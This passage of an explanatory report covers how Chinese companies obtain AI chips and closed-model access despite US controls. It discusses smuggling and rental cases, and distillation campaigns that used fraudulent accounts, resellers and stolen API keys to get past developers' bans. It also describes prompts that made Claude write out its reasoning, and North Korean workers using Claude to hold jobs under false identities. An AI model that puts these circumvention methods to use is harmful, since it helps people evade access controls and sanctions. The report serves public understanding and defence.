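In February 2026 the police concluded that there was insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Because of gaps in the records, the finding does little to establish whether the declarations were true. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people is still open, and none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

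The case became world news in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with Alice Huang (no relation) and returned within two weeks. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls groundless.

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List. A listing requires no finding of guilt, but the department will probably refuse these companies licences for American goods. The linked companies include Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Alibaba called Apex's inclusion a mistake and said Apex had never diverted controlled chips.

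Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls. It had earlier said there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. In November it hired an American law firm to conduct what it called, according to WSVN, a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Megaspeed has not said how many it owns. A count that outsiders could check against the customs data would do much to settle whether chips are missing, although it would not show who is using the remaining ones.

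### Aperia Cloud Services

A buyer that calls itself a cloud company can easily explain ordering far more servers than it could use itself. Singapore prosecutors have charged executives of the Aperia Group, which includes Aperia Cloud Services, with lying to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by saying that an Aperia company would be the end user. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* also describes a charge against Li Ming, who allegedly told Super Micro that a company named Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out.

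Prosecutors say that two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions for more than $100 million. A cloud company can't rent out servers it has sold, so these sales cast doubt on the claim that Aperia was the end user. The average price was about $110,000 a server, well below the $281,000 that each of Earthmade's H100 servers cost, so some may have held weaker chips or none. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the authorities say only that the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips.

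An anonymous tip-off started the investigation. Separately, Bloomberg used loan filings to trace 22 Dell servers that Aperia Cloud Services had bought to a data-centre project in Shanghai, according to the website Freedom Bunker. A Chinese company had listed them among 193 servers it pledged as collateral in January 2025. The company's parent was Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, which Alice Huang founded, although she gave up her shares in 2017. The filings do not establish how the company got the chips or whether Huang was involved in getting them. Dell stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 because of concerns about diversion.

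The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* lists five people charged by 12 November 2026, and prosecutors have also charged six companies. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its former chief executive, Alan Wei, has pleaded not guilty. The most recent defendant, Shi Bingzhe, is due back in court on 4 January 2027. The charges are for fraud and handling its proceeds, because breaking an American export rule is not an offence in Singapore.

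### Rentals in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia

Journalists have traced three arrangements in which the chips apparently stayed where the seller sent them and a Chinese company used them.

In Indonesia, the user was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal traced 32 server racks, containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips, from Nvidia to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, and then to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which paid about $100 million for them. PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent. Indosat secured INF Tech as a customer before it bought the servers.

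Tencent reportedly used a third party to rent computing power from Datasection, a Tokyo cloud company. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts from one large customer for much of its stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the matter said the customer was Tencent. Datasection's accounts are consistent with this. According to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*, a Tokyo firm named NauNau Japan accounted for ¥30.5 billion, essentially all of Datasection's AI infrastructure revenue, in the year to March 2026. Datasection describes the customer behind NauNau as one of the world's largest cloud providers but declines to name it, citing confidentiality.

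Its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, told Barron's, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," Asianet Newsable reported. He evidently knows who the tenant is. The intermediary hid Tencent from investors and the public, but the company that ran the chips could have told a supplier or a regulator who was using them.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has the largest reported plan of this kind. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, was to buy about 500 Blackwell systems from Aivres and install them in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) put the total at roughly 36,000 chips and the cost at potentially more than $2.5 billion. Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), so most of the plan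 had yet to happen. The New York Times has since described another Malaysian site, A201, which is due to open in 2027 and supply a Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

### Whether the rentals were lawful when made

Companies and their lawyers understood renting through intermediaries to be legal under the rules at the time. Lawyers told the Journal that INF Tech's arrangement was legal, Tom's Hardware reported. OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also treats Tencent's access as within the rules then in force, and Nvidia said the rules allowed such clouds by design. ByteDance's plan relied on the same reading of the rules.

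BIS had warned once, in May 2025, that supplying chips to a cloud company that would train models for Chinese firms was a red flag, meaning the seller must find out more. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the concern was possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A seller who investigated and found a finance startup could reasonably have gone ahead.

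BIS's later claim that its 2023 control already covered such deals rests on the words "for an entity". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS takes them to cover any shipment where a Chinese company was the direct or indirect buyer, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, Datasection would be at serious risk of enforcement if nearly all its AI revenue ultimately came from Tencent. Indosat's risk depends on what else was running in the same data centre, which the reporting does not cover. To act against either company, BIS would have to persuade a court that the 2023 control covered more than BIS's own published advice had suggested.

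### How much computing power Chinese firms rent

The reporting covers individual deals, so any total has to be built up from them. ByteDance's plan is priced at $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 a chip. At that price, Aolani's $100 million of working hardware would be about 1,400 chips.

| Tenant and location | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | The Wall Street Journal's count |
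| Tencent, Japan and Australia | Up to 15,000 | Datasection's total, of which Tencent reportedly uses a significant portion |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 1,400 to 36,000 | Aolani's working hardware, and the full plan |
| **Total** | **Up to 53,000** | |

The smuggling prosecutions gave a range of 25,000 to 82,000 chips, but the rented chips are newer. National Law Review puts the TPP of a B200, a common Blackwell chip, at about 36,000, which is 2.3 times that of an H100. If every plan in the table went ahead, these three tenants would have the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s.

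Including Megaspeed's 136,000 chips could more than triple the total, but nobody has published the share that Chinese tenants used. The table probably misses other deals, because leases are private contracts and reporters learned of these deals largely from anonymous sources.

### Renting compared with smuggling

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could rent computing power had little reason to smuggle chips, as National Law Review points out. It got the newest chips in working data centres, and the operator could get repairs from the manufacturer. It also needed much less money at the start. In May 2026, Datasection agreed to pay $325 million for 635 servers, a cost that a tenant can cover gradually through rent as it uses the machines. The tenant's staff did not have to forge an end-user statement or prepare a warehouse for inspectors.

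Users who rent computing power depend on companies that can drop them, whereas a smuggled server in China is out of a foreign landlord's reach. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant while trying to raise billions of dollars for expansion. Tom's Hardware explains that banks lend against predictable rent and dislike tenants who may vanish in a criminal case. Such an eviction could cut off Megaspeed's customers even if they had done nothing wrong.

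Renting also leaves more evidence, since investigators can demand an operator's records far more easily from a company in Tokyo or Jakarta than from one in Shenzhen. A reseller can keep the tenant's name out of the operator's contracts, but the reseller then has proof of the tenant's involvement, so the tenant must trust the reseller as well as the operator.

Big tenants have now largely lost the legal advantage. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies need a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue. ByteDance's full plan would come to about 1.3 billion TPP, more than 100 times the rule's threshold.

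## How is access to closed AI models obtained under false identities?

A Chinese AI company that can't smuggle or rent enough chips can still buy access to a model that an American company trained on plenty of them. People whom a developer has excluded get accounts by registering under a false name, paying a reseller, signing up through a foreign subsidiary or stealing someone else's credentials.

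Most of the detailed evidence concerns Chinese companies accused of collecting American models' answers to train their own. The accusations come from American developers and US agencies, which have commercial and political reasons to make them, and are not court findings. A smaller part of the evidence concerns criminals and North Korean workers.

### How developers decide who may be a customer

Until September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, excluded customers mainly by location. Its terms of service barred use in certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) added an ownership test. Anthropic now refuses any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50%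 owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that operating abroad does little to help them refuse.

Alder Compute, the hypothetical Chilean company that a Shenzhen firm owns through the Seychelles, would fail this test, as it fails the American headquarters test for chips. If a Chinese and a Brazilian firm each owned half of a joint venture, the Chinese share would not be above 50%, so Anthropic would have to judge whether the Chinese firm had control. If the Shenzhen firm hid its ownership of Alder behind a private individual, Alder would probably pass both tests.

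Anthropic's restriction on sales to Chinese firms was new because it depended on who owned the customer. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but ChatGPT was already unavailable there, as RTÉ reported at the time. Some people in China reached ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, which route a user's traffic through another country. OpenAI and Google still limit access by country, but it is unclear whether either would turn away the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm because of its ownership.

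Developers also restrict how customers may use model output. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic bars customers from training competing systems without permission. These terms apply equally to American and Chinese startups.

Anthropic also sells Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where the cloud company holds the customer's account, registration and payment details. A buyer whom Anthropic has banned from its own service might therefore still have an account in good standing with one of these companies, unless Anthropic and the cloud company share information about banned customers.

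### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The developers' shares of these exchanges were very unequal.

| Company | Exchanges | Share | What linked the traffic to the company, according to Anthropic |
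|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly four-fifths | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product roadmap |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |

MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running, and says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot had similar interests and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

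DeepSeek's requests were fewer but more varied. In some, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gives a model in training a method to imitate as well as a result. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme so that the scores could guide another model's training. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such subjects. The accounts sent requests in coordinated bursts and shared payment methods.

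Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence. It relied on metadata (the information that travels with a request), IP addresses (which identify internet connections) and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. Its post describes this evidence but does not reproduce any, so outsiders cannot check it. If the metadata did lead to named researchers, that is strong evidence of who sent the requests. It is weaker evidence that their employers trained models on the answers, though the match with MiniMax's release schedule supports that conclusion.

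None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Other American developers had made similar accusations that month. Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, and that DeepSeek had not commented. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

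### Resellers and shared subscriptions

Anthropic says the Chinese companies bought access from commercial proxy services, so they apparently did not have to register all these accounts themselves. The services resell Claude and other models at scale and replace each account that a developer bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say whether this network's accounts are among the 24,000. If they are, one reseller supplied most of the 24,000, and some of the people using them had nothing to do with distillation.

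A reseller of this kind works much like a front company in the chip trade. The developer sees the reseller's invented customers, not the laboratory behind them.

These services, which US agencies call "transfer stations", sell access at a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Shared subscriptions probably explain part of the discount. A premium subscription costs a fixed amount each month, so a service that spreads many people's requests over a pool of subscriptions can pay far less per request than a business that pays by volume. The agencies also accuse Chinese companies of buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, and they single out StepFun for pooling its employees' accounts. Each subscription in such a pool may belong to a real person who has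 paid for it, in which case the only deception is how many people use it.

Anthropic found that fraudsters most often gained access through accounts for education, security research and startups, and it has tightened verification for all three.

### The larger campaigns of mid-2026

Banning the accounts did not stop the traffic. Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories in its next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, 23 million to Moonshot, 12.1 million to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. These total about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. DeepSeek's exchanges took place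 over 14 days in July. Anthropic also named Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

Three of the operations have published account numbers, and dividing the traffic among the accounts shows how differently they worked.

| Operation | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July | 3,500 | 151 million | About 470, if it ran for all three months |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
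| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | About 300,000 | About 6 |

Alibaba's accounts were far more active than any one person would be. *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (Exame, 2026) explains that Anthropic linked them through a fixed instruction they shared, which made Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic says the answers became training material for Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters reported on 25 June that Anthropic had accused Alibaba in a letter, and Anthropic's count of the traffic runs into July, so the traffic seems to have continued after the complaint. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

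Moonshot used 5,380 accounts, most of them in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic alleges that when customers sent requests to Moonshot's own model, Kimi, the company forwarded some of them to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to people who used its models through other companies' software. Forwarding a request lets the laboratory satisfy a customer and collect a training example at the same time. It also hides both the laboratory and its customer from Anthropic. Cadena 3's *Informe de Anthropic revela ataques de destilación* reports that some of the requests seemed to come from the Chinese military, including one that asked whether a person in surveillance images was behaving abnormally.

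Infobae writes that the customers did not know. Exame's account is more careful and reports that Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told them.

### The US advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic published its report, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies. Five of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, are also on Anthropic's list, and the sixth is StepFun. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made the general accusation, but the advisory gave much more detail about each company.

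The agencies say the six companies have taken billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of how these companies develop models. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware of it, but SecureWorld points out that they offer no direct evidence for this inference.

The agencies' most quoted claim is that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training its V3 model is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek got through distillation. The figure had persuaded many people that a strong model could be made cheaply. But V3 came out in December 2024, and most of the American models that the agencies say DeepSeek targeted, such as Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, appeared in 2025, so they can only have contributed to later DeepSeek models. Of the models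 listed, only some versions of GPT-4 are old enough to have affected the cost figure.

According to SecureWorld, the agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's report may not support this. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos models, and that case may be Zhipu's, since Infobae says Zhipu targeted Fable before giving up and turning to an older model. American officials had first accused Moonshot over K3 in July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported then that researchers saw no evidence for the charge and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

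China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the advisory as groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext against Chinese companies. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the ministry mainly argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. It had responded similarly to the July accusations. CSET's annotated translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

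The defence is partly right, since developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. But it does not address the narrower complaint that the companies used false accounts and resellers to reach services that had excluded them. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

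It is also unclear what the United States could punish, because distillation is not illegal. After the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that amount to theft of intellectual property, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Chinese regulators had told American officials in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific promises. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output.

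### How much distillation explains

The account of the Chengdu talks comes from a November 2026 Reuters investigation, which appeared in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle the matter.

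Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, which show that much of the practice is open. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples to improve a Qwen model. These researchers published their methods under their own names, though they may still have broken OpenAI's terms.

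The Shanghai project also suggests that the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. DeepSeek had 150,000 exchanges to MiniMax's 13 million, but that is still 30 times the number of answers the Shanghai team selected. A well-chosen answer to a hard problem can be more useful for training than thousands of routine ones, and it can be reused many times.

Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and that the student model still needs chips to train on. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

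Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because it requires chips. It says that if Chinese progress depends partly on the outputs of American models, that progress doesn't prove that clever engineering has made the controls pointless, and that restricting chips still limits how much a laboratory can extract and train on. Reuters draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that distillation could undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers build on American capabilities. Both can be true, because distillation may let a company get more out of each chip while leaving it short of chips. Anthropic has long lobbied for the controls and competes with the companies it accuses, so its estimate of how far their progress depends on Claude is not neutral.

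### Stolen credentials

A thief can take over an existing account instead of inventing a customer. Software usually connects to a closed model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who has the key can send requests at the owner's expense, and the developer's records show the owner's name. Identity checks at registration do not prevent this, because the owner is a real customer.

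The clearest published case comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which described several groups of hackers that the company suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. The hackers stole AI keys from the software suppliers of a company they were attacking. One attacker then used a stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued to attack a nonprofit organisation.

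One French-speaking member of the network also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. The operator carelessly left their server's address and several access tokens exposed.

The Chinese campaigns may also have used keys like these. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists stolen credit cards and illegally obtained keys among the means of access. However, it is an aggregator's summary of another site's article and does not give the number of accounts that relied on them. Google's threat analysts have warned more generally that hackers now target companies' cloud computing quotas, which limit how much processing an account can use, according to CNN. A thief with a stolen quota can use rented chips as well as a model until the owner notices the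 bill.

### North Korean workers

North Koreans who use false names to get remote jobs abroad also pose as permitted customers to the AI developers whose models they use to do the work.

Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described North Korean operatives who had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies. Claude helped them invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work once hired. Their wages went to the North Korean state, in breach of international sanctions. Such schemes once relied on people with years of specialist training, but some of these workers apparently could not write basic code or hold a professional conversation in English without Claude.

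In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned similar accounts for producing CVs, cover letters and online profiles for fictitious applicants. It was more cautious about who was behind them, saying it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, only that their behaviour matched schemes Microsoft and Google had linked to North Korea.

The workers wanted the same help with writing and programming that any customer might, and neither company presented their activity as an attempt to copy a model or obtain large amounts of computing power. But once hired, a worker may also be able to use the employer's AI accounts, and the AI developer would then see only an American company with a valid contract.

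## Why does diversion pass through some countries and not others?

A person can open a false account for a closed model from almost anywhere, but a server has to be housed in a particular country. The known cases mostly went through countries whose governments are capable of stopping smugglers. The hardware prosecutions involve routes through the United States and then through Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong. In the rental cases, the chips were in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia. All these cases concern Chinese users, and none involves Libya, Somalia or any other territory where armed groups control the roads and ports.

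"Weak government" covers four conditions that help a smuggler in different ways.

| Condition | Example | Part in the AI chip cases |
|---|---|---|
| No local law against re-export | Singapore, for chips that only American rules restrict | Sending chips on to China breaks no local law unless someone lies about it |
| A law that officials cannot enforce | Malaysia since July 2025 | Exporting the chips needs a permit, but officials don't know who imports them |
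| Secret company ownership | British Virgin Islands | A company registered there owned Megaspeed for part of 2023 |
| Territory that armed groups hold | Eastern Myanmar, parts of Libya | None known |

### What the published indices measure

The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, publishes the Financial Secrecy Index, which combines how much secrecy a country's laws allow with how much financial business the country does for foreigners. In the 2025 edition the United States ranked first and Singapore third. Both are prominent in the chip cases, but their high ranks are weak evidence that secrecy attracted the smugglers, because an index weighted by size tends to put large financial centres near the top.

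FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, keeps a black list and a grey list of countries with poor defences against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. In October 2025 the black list consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. None of the five countries that BIS has since named as diversion risks was on either list. The British Virgin Islands had joined the grey list in June 2025.

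The Peddling Peril Index comes closest to measuring export controls. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, uses it to score countries on their laws against illegal trade in weapons-related goods and on how well they detect and punish that trade. A country can score well and still let AI chips through, because most national export-control laws follow lists agreed by many governments, and the American limits on AI chips are not on those lists. None of the three indices measures whether a government will stop a chip that only the United States restricts.

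### Why chips go to well-connected places

American export rules explain part of the pattern. A smuggler who named a buyer in Tripoli would have needed a licence, which BIS usually refuses for destinations in Country Group D:5, whereas one who named an ordinary buyer in Kuala Lumpur needed no licence until November 2026.

The buyer also has to be believable. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, so an order for several hundred servers there looks ordinary. Most sellers would question whether a buyer placing the same order from Mogadishu had enough electricity to run the servers.

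A country needs much better infrastructure to host chips for rent than to transship them. A thousand eight-chip H100 servers continuously draw 5.6 megawatts for the chips alone, and more for cooling. The chips need fast connections because they constantly exchange results during training. One failed part can stall the whole run, so the operator needs spare parts and technicians nearby. Tenants in Shanghai also need good international links. Few places where militias control the power supply can offer all this.

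Known cases probably exaggerate somewhat how concentrated diversion is in certain countries. Reporters traced Megaspeed's chips using customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. A few servers sent through a country without usable trade records could easily go unnoticed, though tens of thousands of chips would be harder to miss.

Chip-making machines have also been diverted through well-governed countries. The American manufacturer Applied Materials sent ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon, to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a blacklisted Chinese company without a licence. In February 2026 BIS (2026) announced a settlement of about $252 million over shipments worth about $126 million.

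### Singapore and other countries' export controls

CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reported that Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that the country was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows the multilateral control lists. Tan added that the authorities would investigate companies that used deception to evade foreign controls, and the fraud charges in the Aperia case follow that approach.

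Prime Minister Lawrence Wong took the same position after BIS named Singapore in November 2026. He said Singapore did not want companies to use it as a conduit and was working on a mechanism that would let the United States do its own enforcement, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

Trade figures make Singapore look like a bigger transit point than it is. Chen's *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* reports that Nvidia attributed about 22% of its revenue, or $10.2 billion, to Singapore in the quarter ending in July 2025. That share is based on where customers are billed. Tan said that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. If so, at least 95% of the hardware billed there went somewhere else.

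A company can buy chips through an office in Singapore without the chips passing through Singapore's customs. Infobae's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026) reports Wong's explanation that some of Megaspeed's chips never entered the country, which limits what its investigators can do. Wong also says the government knows exactly how the chips inside Singapore are deployed, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. This may well be true, but only a small share of the chips arrives there.

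The two governments were also slow to share information about Megaspeed. According to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, said Singapore had been investigating for four months before it realised that BIS was also interested in the company. It realised this around June 2025, when BIS wanted to inspect Megaspeed.

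### Malaysia's permit rule and disclosure plan

Malaysia changed its law under American pressure. In March 2025 its trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Malay Mail, *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny*, 2025). Singapore had just charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly went through Malaysia. Zafrul said investigators had found no evidence that the chips reached the intended Malaysian data centre.

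Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule covers exports and transit but not imports, and without import records officials have little chance of noticing that chips have left. Infobae cites American media reports that Megaspeed bought more than $800 million worth of chips for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026. If that is right, Megaspeed bought them after the permit rule began and after Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list.

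Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of importers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

His statements over the previous weeks suggest that the ministry had little information. On 12 November he said that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Six days later he said he had yet to see documents showing that any tenant had done so, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he also said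 on 12 November that he saw no law under which to investigate Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix if it had bought the chips for its own data centres. By 24 November his ministry was checking the company with other agencies.

Malaysia's government plans to make data centres disclose their operators, their locations, how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. The requirement will cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to bring a separate data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the paper that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements.

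Electricity figures would help, but Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that they can't reveal how many chips a site has. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, so chips drawing 7 megawatts could be 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s. Consumption also varies with the workload, and cooling and other equipment add to the total. The figures would be much more useful for detecting an empty building. A site that had declared 10,000 H100s but drew half a megawatt for months would be suspicious, although newly imported chips can wait a while for installation. An accurate count would require physical inspections, and Johari has not said whether the law will provide for them.

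### Why BIS named five countries

BIS cited the risk of diversion for all five countries on its list. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that the four in Southeast Asia had been hubs for chips bound for China or rented to Chinese laboratories (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). He said that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand.

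Brazil fits this explanation less well. None of the smuggling cases in the United States, Singapore or Taiwan ran through it. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that the US government listed Brazil because its data centres are growing rapidly and Huawei has cloud operations there. Washington does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. Fedasiuk, who said he does not follow Brazil closely, also mentioned its looser rules on disclosing who runs a company. That criticism applies to the United States too, since the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners in March 2025.

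Diplomatic relations seem to matter as well as risk. In July 2026 BIS allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips there without a licence. It cited the country's defence partnership with the United States and commitment to preventing diversion, and also mentioned the Emirates' promised investments in American data centres. Governments on the list of five have a reason to seek similar terms, because BIS will judge licence applications partly on how well the buyer's country controls exports and cooperates with BIS, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that BIS may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade those countries' export status.

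The main objection is that lists of this kind punish lawful buyers. A company with an American parent needs no licence, provided its supplier reports the sales each month. A Brazilian or Singaporean competitor has to apply and wait. ABES, which represents about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, told Exame that this could create unequal competition, and it worries about universities that need advanced computing. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a two-tier market that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, objects on grounds of sovereignty, because although Brazil can still buy, its decisions about infrastructure now depend on a foreign government.

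The objection is reasonable, especially for Brazil, where the rule burdens buyers because of a risk that nobody has publicly shown. American ownership also doesn't guarantee that a buyer is safe, since Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade were American companies. On the other hand, a licence requirement is not a ban, as the Brazilian government has said, and vetting only suspicious buyers would require knowing who they are. The harm from the rule will depend on how fast BIS processes applications. Neither ABES nor the Brazilian government has estimated the cost.

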